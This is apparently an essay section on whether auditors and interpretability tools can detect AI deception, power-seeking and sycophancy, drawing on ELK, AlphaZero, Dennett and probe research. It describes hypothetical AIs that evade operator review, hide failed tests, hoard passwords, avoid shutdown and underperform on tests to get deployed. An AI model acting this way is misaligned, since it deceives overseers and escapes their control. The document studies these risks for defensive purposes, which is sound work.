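The best real evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from its network. This supports the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than evidence from language models, which learn from human writing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

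They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, and assumed that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. To find candidates, they chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line it chose with inferior lines it rejected. If *z*⁺_t and *z*⁻_t are the activations *t* moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

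minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺_t ≥ *v* · *z*⁻_t for every *t*

In other words, at every step the chosen line has at least as much of whatever *v* measures as the alternative. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero.

The researchers then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it would from training on random positions. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games span 8,269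 dimensions of activation space and the grandmasters' games span 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

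| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first put it on a different square, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreat it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move leaves Black's king slightly exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but would be lost without that pawn move. This grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

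Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. The study compared the software student's results with a baseline of training on random positions, but it had no baseline for the grandmasters, so their scores could reflect either learning a specific concept or getting used to AlphaZero's style. The novelty filter also measures what appears in human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea without often playing it.

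The earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a failure involving one of these concepts, which was gaining space and piece activity while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero prioritises familiar considerations differently from human players. For instance, humans are taught to get the king to safety early, while AlphaZero is more willing to leave it in the centre. If this is typical, much of what AlphaZero knows and humans don't consists of ideas they already have, combined in ways that are new to them.

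### Is a teachable concept still alien?

A concept that grandmasters can learn from a few examples isn't alien by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but by Pierucci and colleagues' definition it may have been a xeno-representation until the grandmasters learned it, because *H* depends on which concepts people have available. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it affects what we can conclude from the chess study. Schut and colleagues discarded every candidate that failed their teachability test, so they were unlikely to find an untranslatable concept. The two concepts on which scores fell aren't good candidates either, because with only four puzzles before and four after, the scores could easily have fallen by chance.

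It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, since they improved at finding the moves but no one has stated the concepts precisely. Schut and colleagues call one of them "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They add that a truly new concept may need a new word. Learning to recognise a concept without being able to define it might be enough for an auditor who only has to spot a feature when it matters. But an undefined concept would be hard to write into a safety standard, or to defend to a developer who disagreed.

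The study's main lesson for audits is that a feature can be real, useful to the model, and missing from ordinary human practice, yet still learnable by people. This is encouraging for Explanatory Optimism, but less so about the effort required, since several of the world's best players made only partial progress on 13 concepts in a game with fixed rules.

### A translator or a simulator

An auditor who can't learn a model's concepts might train another system to translate them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could fail without anyone noticing. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The footage then looks fine, but the model may contain information that it is misleading.

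Suppose the cameras guard a diamond. Developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state *s* and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations that people understand well enough to answer correctly. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two things the reporter might learn. It might become a direct translator, which converts what *s* represents into human terms. Or it might become a human simulator, which works out what the cameras will show, *o*(*s*), and then gives the answer *h*(*o*(*s*)) that a person would give after watching. In every training example,

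translation of *s* = *h*(*o*(*s*))

because the people who supplied the answers were right. Both reporters get full marks. They differ only when something fools the cameras, which is when the developers most need the truth.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is difficult even when the AI's concepts can be translated into human ones. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that a direct translation exists and that nobody knows how to find it. Unfamiliar concepts make the problem worse because a reporter that translates them has to be more complicated, and training may favour a simpler reporter that just answers as a human would. Simulating a human's answers requires only a good model of people, which language models already have, so the human concepts that reassure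 some auditors also make this failure more likely.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the proposed remedy of rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers vary with the state without becoming any more truthful. Tools that turn activations into text could have the same problem, because an explanation that satisfies a human judge may only reproduce what the judge would have guessed.

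### Where alien concepts are most likely

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. On his reading, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have fundamentally alien ontologies, "at least in the places which matter". Wentworth gives this a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

Wentworth thinks that in that case interpretability would provide at best weak correlations that don't generalise well, and better tools wouldn't fix this. Developers couldn't reliably give a system human values, or even get it to follow instructions as people mean them. In the extreme version, human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's ontology. Wentworth considers this version oversimplified and thinks Yudkowsky actually expects that a faithful translation would be very long in the system's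 internal language, so developers would have to specify it with great precision.

A reply under the post, apparently from Yudkowsky, is more specific about where to expect trouble. The commenter wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. The commenter expects an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern what the system can do, and most of all when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is an example of a reflective concept. A system with nothing like effort might sort problems by which of several methods work on them, and have no general notion of ease. The commenter also considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction) heavily reflective.

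*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced systems are unlikely to replace perceptual concepts, such as dogs and trees, with alien ones, but very likely to replace theoretical concepts, because people have kept replacing their own theories with more useful ones. For example, our physics differs from that of the ancient Greeks, although our idea of a dog is much the same. The essay also argues that advanced systems will invent specialised concepts for particular tasks, as people did when they invented chess.

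Neither account is reassuring for audits, because audits mostly concern things more like "easy to understand" than like dogs or electrons. Whether a model is being honest depends on what it represents as true, and whether it is holding back depends on what it could have done. One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that any system that predicts people well would need fairly explicit representations of human values, but accepted that these needn't have much to do with the system's own values. As with deception, a model can use a concept to predict people without using it to choose its own actions.

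### Davidson's objection and Dupré's middle way

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he attacks the view that different minds might organise experience with different schemes, so that what is true for one isn't true for another. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he identifies a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A truly different scheme would then be a language we couldn't translate into ours.

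Davidson argues that we would have no reason to call something a language if we couldn't translate any of it, because we credit people with beliefs and meanings by finding that much of what they say makes sense to us. He thinks partial failure of translation doesn't establish that others have different concepts either. We can interpret strangers only against a large background of agreement, and where they then seem to differ from us, nothing settles whether they have different concepts or just different opinions.

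Applied to models, the objection is that a feature nobody can interpret may cause behaviour without being a concept. Harding's misrepresentation condition raises the same difficulty for Pierucci and colleagues. Davidson also noticed that people who describe radically different schemes do so in their own language, which suggests that the schemes aren't so different. Pierucci and colleagues have this problem too, because their hypothetical examples become less alien the more clearly they explain them.

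The objection counts against alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strong sense, but it doesn't remove the auditor's problem. An uninterpretable state that makes a model hide failed tests is dangerous whether or not it counts as a concept. Davidson's link between concepts and language is also open to dispute. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates, and uses his own work to construct alternative schemes that don't require untranslatable languages.

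The philosopher John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" is a middle position. Dupré argues that there are many legitimate ways to classify things, which serve different purposes and can cut across one another while all picking out real differences. When he set out the view, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks would not group them with lilies. Botanists classify plants by how they are related and cooks by flavour, and neither group is wrong. This view is compatible with Davidson's, because a cook can learn what the botanist means.

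A model's categories could differ from ours in the same way. Suppose training has rewarded a model for reports that graders accept, and it has come to sort reports by whether a grader would object. It would group false reports that nobody will check with many true ones, and lies that a grader would catch with true statements that graders dislike. This distinction would be real and would drive the model's behaviour, but it would differ from the distinction between honesty and deception. A probe trained on lies that people had detected could miss the lies nobody will check, which matter most.

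There is no single word for that distinction, but a sentence of English describes it well enough, once someone thinks to look. It's hard to know where to look because, on Dupré's view, there is no short list of correct categories to check. Knowing what purpose a classification serves can narrow the search. The grandmasters knew that AlphaZero's training had rewarded it for winning at chess, which was also their goal, but auditors often don't know what a language model's training has actually rewarded.

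## The view that safety properties belong to no single internal state

Auditors usually hope to find a model's concepts as states inside the model, whether those concepts are human or alien. On the third view, an auditor with perfect tools could examine every layer and still find no state that corresponds to deception or power-seeking. One reason is that some safety properties depend on things outside the model, such as what a user believes. A separate reason is that some of a model's dispositions may come from its computation as a whole, without any part representing them.

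### What deception requires outside the model

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) turns the philosophical definition of deception into formal conditions. A structural causal game is a diagram with variables for chance events and for each agent's decisions and payoffs. Arrows show which variables influence which and what each agent can observe. Each agent chooses a policy, a rule for making its decisions, that maximises its expected payoff.

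Their main example is a war game. A signaller, *S*, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. *S* knows which, but the target, *T*, doesn't. *S* defends or retreats, and *T* sees this and decides whether to attack. *T* gets 1 point for attacking a weak *S* or leaving a strong one alone. *S* gets 2 points if *T* doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, *S* always defends and *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. A weak *S* gets 2 points by defending and only 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. *T* leaves every defender alone because nine out of ten are strong.

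To say that a weak *S* deceives *T*, we need definitions of belief and intention, and Ward and colleagues base both on behaviour. An agent believes a statement *φ* if it acts as though it knew *φ* to be true, and would have acted differently if it had known *φ* to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen something else had the effect been certain anyway. *S* then deceives *T* about *φ* if:

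1. *S* intends to influence what *T* decides;
2. *T* believes *φ*, although *φ* is false;
3. *S* doesn't itself believe *φ*.

In the war game, *φ* is "*S* is strong", and a weak *S* that defends meets all three conditions. Ward and colleagues contrast this with a submarine that honestly reports the position of a minefield to another submarine. Noise garbles the message and gives the receiver a false belief that the sender didn't intend. They also describe a tennis umpire who sees the ball with 99% accuracy and wrongly calls it in. The player then believes the wrong call, but the umpire believes it too.

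Condition 2 depends only on facts outside *S*, namely what *T* believes and whether *φ* is true. Conditions 1 and 3 concern what *S* would do in other circumstances, for example if *T* were never going to attack. A model's weights determine what it would do, but its activations during one conversation may not contain that information, so the auditor may have to run the model on other conversations. Even that may not be enough, since behaviour may not fully determine an agent's beliefs and intentions, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

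Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar point about a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. A poker player's bluff depends on what the opponent is likely to think, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened.

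A model's activations can be the same whether or not it deceives anyone, as with the two users who received the same false test report. Suppose a car dealer's model may accept anything above £7,000 for a car but tells buyers it can't go below £9,000. A customer believes this and pays £9,000. A trainee salesperson who has read the model's instructions gets the same reply while practising, and is neither deceived nor harmed. If the text of the two conversations is identical, any detector that reads only the activations will give both the same result, so it will be wrong about one of them however well the auditor has trained it.

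Looking for attempts to deceive instead works fairly well, because auditors would also want to know about failed attempts. Looking for attempts is less helpful for power-seeking.

### Power-seeking and sycophancy

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model an agent's environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives each state a reward, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. *V*\*_R(*s*, *γ*) is the most discounted reward that an agent with goal *R* can expect if it starts in state *s*. The power of a state is then an average over many possible goals, drawn from a distribution *D*:

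POWER_D(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*_R(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)], with *R* drawn from *D*

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power. But if *D* contains only goals that reward being shut down, shutdown has the most POWER.

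The formula does not refer to anything inside the agent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) shows how much an agent's classification as power-seeking depends on its environment. In one example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that for most goals it offers at least as much power as either room. An agent that enters Dreamland therefore counts as seeking power, although it has effectively shut itself down.

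Thorstad aims to challenge the claim that AI systems will tend to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' results are compatible with an agent that seeks power to help people or save the whales. Auditors fear an agent that would take power from people and greatly harm them in doing so, and the POWER measure doesn't distinguish such an agent from others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers several other formal definitions of power and argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict what AI agents do if the agents will have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Whether they will have that chance also depends on their situation.

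An auditor could look for attempts to gain power, but a model might gain power without representing it as power. Suppose a software agent saves every password it comes across, because passwords are often useful. The passwords open nothing in a test environment, but in a company's live systems they might give the agent control of the payroll. The agent's internal state could be the same in both places, and "this might be useful later" would describe it well.

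Sycophancy involves a comparison between two answers to the same question, one given to a user who has expressed a view and one to a user who hasn't. The model is sycophantic if the first answer is closer to the user's view and the user gave it no good reason to move. The activations from one conversation cover only one of these answers. If a user calls their own essay brilliant and the model agrees, that may be sycophancy. But if the model would have praised the same essay whoever sent it, the praise reflects poor judgment instead.

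Auditors can supply the other half by running the second conversation. Smith and colleagues therefore think behavioural tests can measure sycophancy and changes to ordinary post-training can probably reduce it. Angelou and Smith (2025) also distinguish sycophancy from strategic deception in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. They argue that a strategic deceiver would behave differently if the facts were different, while a purely sycophantic model is less responsive to the facts. A real model could be a mixture of the two. For example, the model that reported a pass because its user wanted to ship might have told the truth to a user who could check.

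A property that depends on the outside world can still leave a reliable trace inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogation, which works to the extent it does because people tend to be stressed when they lie, although they can lie without stress. Similarly, a model might have a feature that is active on false statements regardless of who made them, which a lie detector could use. In the car example, a probe based on such a feature would flag the conversation with the trainee as well as the one with the customer. This hardly matters if nearly all the conversations are with customers, but the auditor has to check the trace again whenever the model's surroundings change. A detector that works when the model talks to customers may give mostly false alarms if the dealer starts using the model mainly to train staff.

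### Four links between mental descriptions and algorithms

Even a property that depends only on the model might not correspond to any single internal state. Angelou and Smith distinguish two levels of description. "The model wants the user to think the tests passed" is an intentional description, because it attributes beliefs and desires to the model. "This direction is active at layer 20" is an algorithmic description, because it is about how the model works. They argue that interpretability researchers have concentrated on algorithms and neglected how the two levels relate, and they describe four possible relationships.

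In the most convenient case, simple correspondence, one variable in the algorithm matches one intentional state. An example is the "refusal direction" that researchers have found in some models, which reliably triggers a refusal. An auditor can replace the claim "the model has decided to refuse" with a reading of that variable. If deception works the same way, the auditor only has to find the right direction.

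A second possibility is that an intentional state may be made of simpler intentional states, and those of still simpler ones, down to some that do correspond in a simple way to the model's internal states. The false test report might be like this, and each of its components could also be present in honest conversations. Angelou and Smith propose splitting strategic deception into component capabilities and studying those separately.

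A network might also store the same fact in three slightly different ways and use a different one depending on how the user words the question. An auditor who found only one of them could monitor it correctly and still miss the other two.

The hardest case is emergence from a process that nobody can simplify. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. In general, you can only find out what a pattern will do by running the game. But patterns called gliders keep their shape as they travel diagonally across the grid, so you can predict where one will be in 40 steps, even though the rules cover only cells and their neighbours. Angelou and Smith suggest that a model's intentional states could be like gliders. The model would then represent these states tacitly, meaning that they show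 in its behaviour but it doesn't store them as separate items.

If safety properties belong to no single internal state, it may be a mistake to look for the part of the model that corresponds to deception. Angelou and Smith borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything the visitor has already seen is organised, not another building. An auditor who has examined all of a model's features and still asks which one is the deception could be making the same mistake.

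Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that makes discovered attacks so often that its opponents learn to expect them. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it attacks something. The program chooses its moves by tree search, as AlphaZero does, and it may have no feature for discovered attacks because each one results from a separate search. The opponents' description of the program is accurate and helps them win, but a programmer would find nothing in the code that corresponds to it.

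In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, applies the same reasoning to AlphaZero. Researchers have decoded many chess concepts from its network, so some of its knowledge is explicit there. But if it chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons for that choice may not be represented in anything smaller than the whole system. The program has to record its decision at some point, but an observer who reads that record learns only which move it is about to make.

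Language models don't obviously work like this. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and Smith and colleagues offer the chess program mainly to show that such a case is possible. They add that a model that reasons in its activations instead of in words might be somewhat similar. An agent on a long task might be too. Suppose it keeps rewriting a report until an automated checker accepts it. The checker might accept a misleading version even if the agent never aimed to mislead anyone.

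### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

How much tacit representation matters depends on how much of a model consists of explicit features. Smith's essay separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak feature hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions in activation space. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all of their features this way. Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis, but warned that finding more examples doesn't establish the strong one.

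Many researchers also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, which Smith calls monosemanticity. This assumption could be false even if the strong hypothesis is true. A direction might work like the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. It would have a precise job, but you couldn't understand it from the model's input or output text.

If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely, and auditors could in principle check every entry for danger. If either is false, auditors may still find something worrying in a catalogue, but they can't use it to show that the model contains no other dangers. Smith describes this as the difference between looking for existence proofs and exhaustive guarantees.

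Smith's argument against the strong picture comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose you explain how a chess player knows where a knight can go by saying that the player consults a mental chessboard. You then have to explain how the player knows the knight's moves on that board. A further representation only postpones the problem, so at some point the player must simply be able to tell where the knight can go. Smith's other example is bacteria, which behave much as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants. This pattern comes from many separate behaviours, and no part of a bacterium represents the goal.

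In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it should have been more confident and that its title should have said "is wrong". Smith now considers that a regress rules out any version of the strong hypothesis that includes monosemanticity: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something must still explain how the feature understands it. Smith finds it more defensible to say that directions are the model's main internal format while leaving their meaning open, but is sceptical of that too. Smith also notes that the strong hypothesis has become much less influential among interpretability researchers, and names tacit representation as one of the points most likely to remain important.

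The regress argument is less damaging for audits than this verdict suggests, because it shows that some abilities must be tacit but not that deception is one of them. People follow the grammar of their own language without being able to state most of its rules, but they can think "I'm going to lie about this". A deception feature also only has to be active when the model deceives for an auditor to use it. It doesn't have to explain how the model understands deception.

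Experiments haven't settled the matter. One commenter on Smith's essay tried steering a wide range of concepts and took the poor results for many of them as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. The commenter doubted, however, that current techniques can distinguish between the hypothesis being false and its being true but involving features people can't interpret. Responding to a similar doubt, Smith said that finding a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the feature model would count against the hypothesis, and pointed to work on features that need more than one dimension. For now, an auditor who can't find a deception feature may not be able to tell whether the model represents deception tacitly or has an alien feature in its place.

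### Deception without a deceptive step

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes a problem called deep deceptiveness, in which an AI deceives its operators although no single step in its thinking looks deceptive. In his deliberately fanciful example, an AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to cut off any thought that leads towards deception. The AI notices that very long instructions cause long delays, which occur because the operators are reviewing them. But the AI can't think about the reason, since that would be a step towards evading the review.

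When the AI's thoughts keep breaking off, a general troubleshooting process takes over. It translates the situation into an abstract network, in which some points represent operators and some numbers represent how carefully each one tends to check. It then searches the network and finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way around its operators' scrutiny without having a thought that its training would have cut off.

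Every technique in the story is useful elsewhere. The AI uses the same kind of search to play strategy games and to route traffic through computer networks, so training it to avoid such searches would make it worse at both. Soares argues that "deceiving the operators would help" is a fact about the AI's situation, not a property of any particular thought. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find that one too. *Truth and Advantage* treats deception as one instance of the wider difficulty of stopping a capable AI from exploiting advantages it knows about.

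The story isn't evidence that any real model works this way, and auditors have more hope of detecting the deception than it first appears. Information about how carefully each operator checks has to enter the network, and the resulting plan depends on it. An auditor who traced that information from start to finish could see what was going on, which makes this a case of composition rather than irreducible emergence. But the auditor would have to follow the whole chain and work out what the points in the network represented. Soares sees two ways to address the problem. Developers could ensure that deceiving them wouldn't help the AI, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless steps start to combine into deception.

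### Can a probe work without a theory?

Angelou and Smith wrote that even many more interpretability results probably wouldn't be enough to build a reliable deception detector. A commenter under their post worried that they were dismissing useful tools for being imperfect. The commenter argued that interpretability tools can sometimes already catch a model that believes one thing and says another, and that even if deception has no neat internal counterpart, it would help to know that it happens in one half of the network and not the other. Smith replied that they didn't disagree much. Some intentional states may well have simple internal counterparts, Smith wrote, but researchers shouldn't assume that every state they care about has something like a refusal direction.

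The commenter then suggested a workaround. If a model's belief in a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, has a simple internal counterpart, auditors could detect every intentional lie by checking whether the model believes the opposite of what it says. Strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying, so a model that never lies isn't strategically deceptive.

Smith mainly doubted the starting assumption that a model's beliefs are stored somewhere an auditor could look them up. That might hold for fixed facts like capital cities, but auditors care about beliefs like "this safeguard is adequate" or "there are no security flaws in this program", which a model has to work out as it goes and may not store anywhere. Smith also questioned whether all strategic deception is lying, since someone can tell you what you want to hear without knowing or caring whether it's true. The commenter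 accepted that this could happen, but thought models might keep track of what's true even when it has little effect on what they say. Another, simpler gap in the argument is that true statements can mislead, as when a model writes "98 tests passed" and leaves out the two failures.

Another reply, apparently from Angelou, was that even if every safety-relevant state has a simple counterpart, researchers may not have the tools to find those counterparts before models can carry out a deceptive plan.

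A different commenter expected that partial solutions would have great practical value even if nobody solves Angelou and Smith's problem. Smith replied that the post was perhaps overconfident and was mostly meant to apply to detectors that work by finding a deception circuit or representation. Smith wasn't sure that a supervised probe for one particular kind of bad behaviour needs to solve the problem. Such a probe only needs activations that differ consistently between the good and bad examples, and nobody has to know why they differ. This concession is important because supervised probes are what researchers most often propose for detecting deception.

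Smith and colleagues argue that a probe will generalise beyond its training examples only if the cases share some mechanism. As an extreme case, they imagine a "model" that is just an enormous table of stored answers. We might call some of the answers deceptive, but where an answer sits in the table has nothing to do with whether it's deceptive, so a probe trained on some of the lies couldn't detect the others. A real table of this kind would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception, such as trained reflexes, to have separate mechanisms, so a probe trained on reflexes might miss strategic deception.

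Smith points out that researchers normally label the training examples by looking at the model's behaviour, and that calling an answer a lie already makes a claim about what the model believes.

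## The view that deception and goals are patterns in behaviour

On the fourth view, to have a belief or goal is to behave as something with that belief or goal would. Researchers would therefore have to judge what a model believes from its behaviour, even if they could read its activations perfectly. Deception is then a pattern in a model's behaviour across many situations, and activations can only provide evidence of it.

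### Three ways to predict a system

Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts two ideas about belief. One is that whether you believe there is milk in the fridge is a fact about your insides, like whether you have a virus, which other people can guess at and a good enough brain scientist could check. The other is that it is more like whether you have style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett draws on both, arguing that belief is objective, but that people can detect it only by using a particular strategy for predicting behaviour and can confirm it only by the strategy's success.

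Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance and compares it with two others. You could predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts, which is the physical stance. It is much easier to take the design stance and assume that the clock will work as designed, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To take the intentional stance, you treat the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, you can predict that a chess program won't take your knight if it "knows" that it would lose a rook by doing so, and you don't need to read its code. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour you can reliably predict this way in many different situations really does have beliefs.

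Under this strategy, an auditor starts by assuming that a system believes every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the system had reason to trust. So if a model has read a log in which two tests failed and then reports a pass, the auditor assumes by default that it knew about the failures. Anyone who thinks it made an honest mistake has to explain how, perhaps by showing that the log was incomplete.

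Dennett also warns against relying too much on what people say. If you order baked beans and the waiter asks "How many?", you have to state a more exact desire than you had. When people speak, they constantly have to state beliefs and desires more exactly than they hold them, which makes it tempting to picture beliefs as sentences stored in the head. The temptation is even greater with a model that writes out its reasoning.

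### Why such patterns count as real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares beliefs with centres of gravity to explain why they may be more than convenient fictions, even if they are whatever makes a method of prediction work. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to describe real forces. Dennett contrasts them with the equally well-defined but useless "Dennett's lost sock center", a point determined by the locations of every sock he has ever lost.

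Dennett then proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots that shows five black bars, with some of the dots wrong at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. You could instead send a short description of the bars and a list of the wrong dots. If some message like that is shorter, the pattern is real, even if nobody has noticed it. By standard information theory, if a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, the list takes about

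900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits

The list of wrong dots takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25% are. At 50%, the list alone takes 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern has gone.

The same test applies to a model. The sentence "It reports what its user hopes to hear unless the user can check" might summarise thousands of conversations, with a short list of exceptions. If so, the pattern is real by Dennett's test, whatever the activations look like. In *True Believers*, Dennett also imagines a Martian who predicts people's movements from physics alone. The Martian would be astonished that ordinary people, who can't do the calculations, so often predict each other correctly, because it would have every physical fact but still be missing a pattern.

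According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the pattern we see in people's behaviour is informative only if a hidden process in the head produces it in pure form, before errors and interference blur it. Auditors who insist on finding a deception feature make a similar demand. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although people can't in practice do without the word. That sounds closer to eliminativism than to the "mild realism" of *Real Patterns*. An auditor can leave this dispute open, because what matters for an audit is whether the pattern will continue in untested situations.

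On Dennett's view, if a probe's result conflicts with the model's wider behaviour, the auditor should rely on the behaviour. Suppose a deception probe gives the false test report a high score, but the model reports failures accurately whenever it has a complete log, even to users who want to hear that the tests passed. The probe has probably detected something other than deception. The lack of a deception feature doesn't rule out deception either, since the model may represent it only tacitly. Internal evidence is still valuable, because it may indicate what the model would do in situations that the auditor can't create.

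### Strategy or reflex?

Smith and colleagues apply Dennett's approach to AI deception. They summarise it as a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two often lets you predict the third. If a dog wants food and believes that nobody is watching, you can guess that it will eat an unattended sandwich. Programmers reason about models in the same way. A programmer who says that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one packaging tool when it uses another knows to name the right tool in the next prompt.

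A deception detector needs examples that researchers have correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, because they often can't tell a strategy from a reflex, sincere deceit from role-play, or a lie from a changed belief. The distinction between strategies and reflexes comes from a framework that Mitchell and Thompson developed for animals in 1986. Smith and colleagues adapt it as follows:

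| Level | In nature | In AI | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator makes pictures that another network can't tell from photographs | Nothing the deceiver can do at the time |
| Conditioned | A dog whines at the door because whining gets it opened | A model has learned to give wrong answers to users called Alice | Removing the cue |
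| Strategic | A poker player bluffs | A model underperforms on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed | Changing what the deceiver believes about its target |

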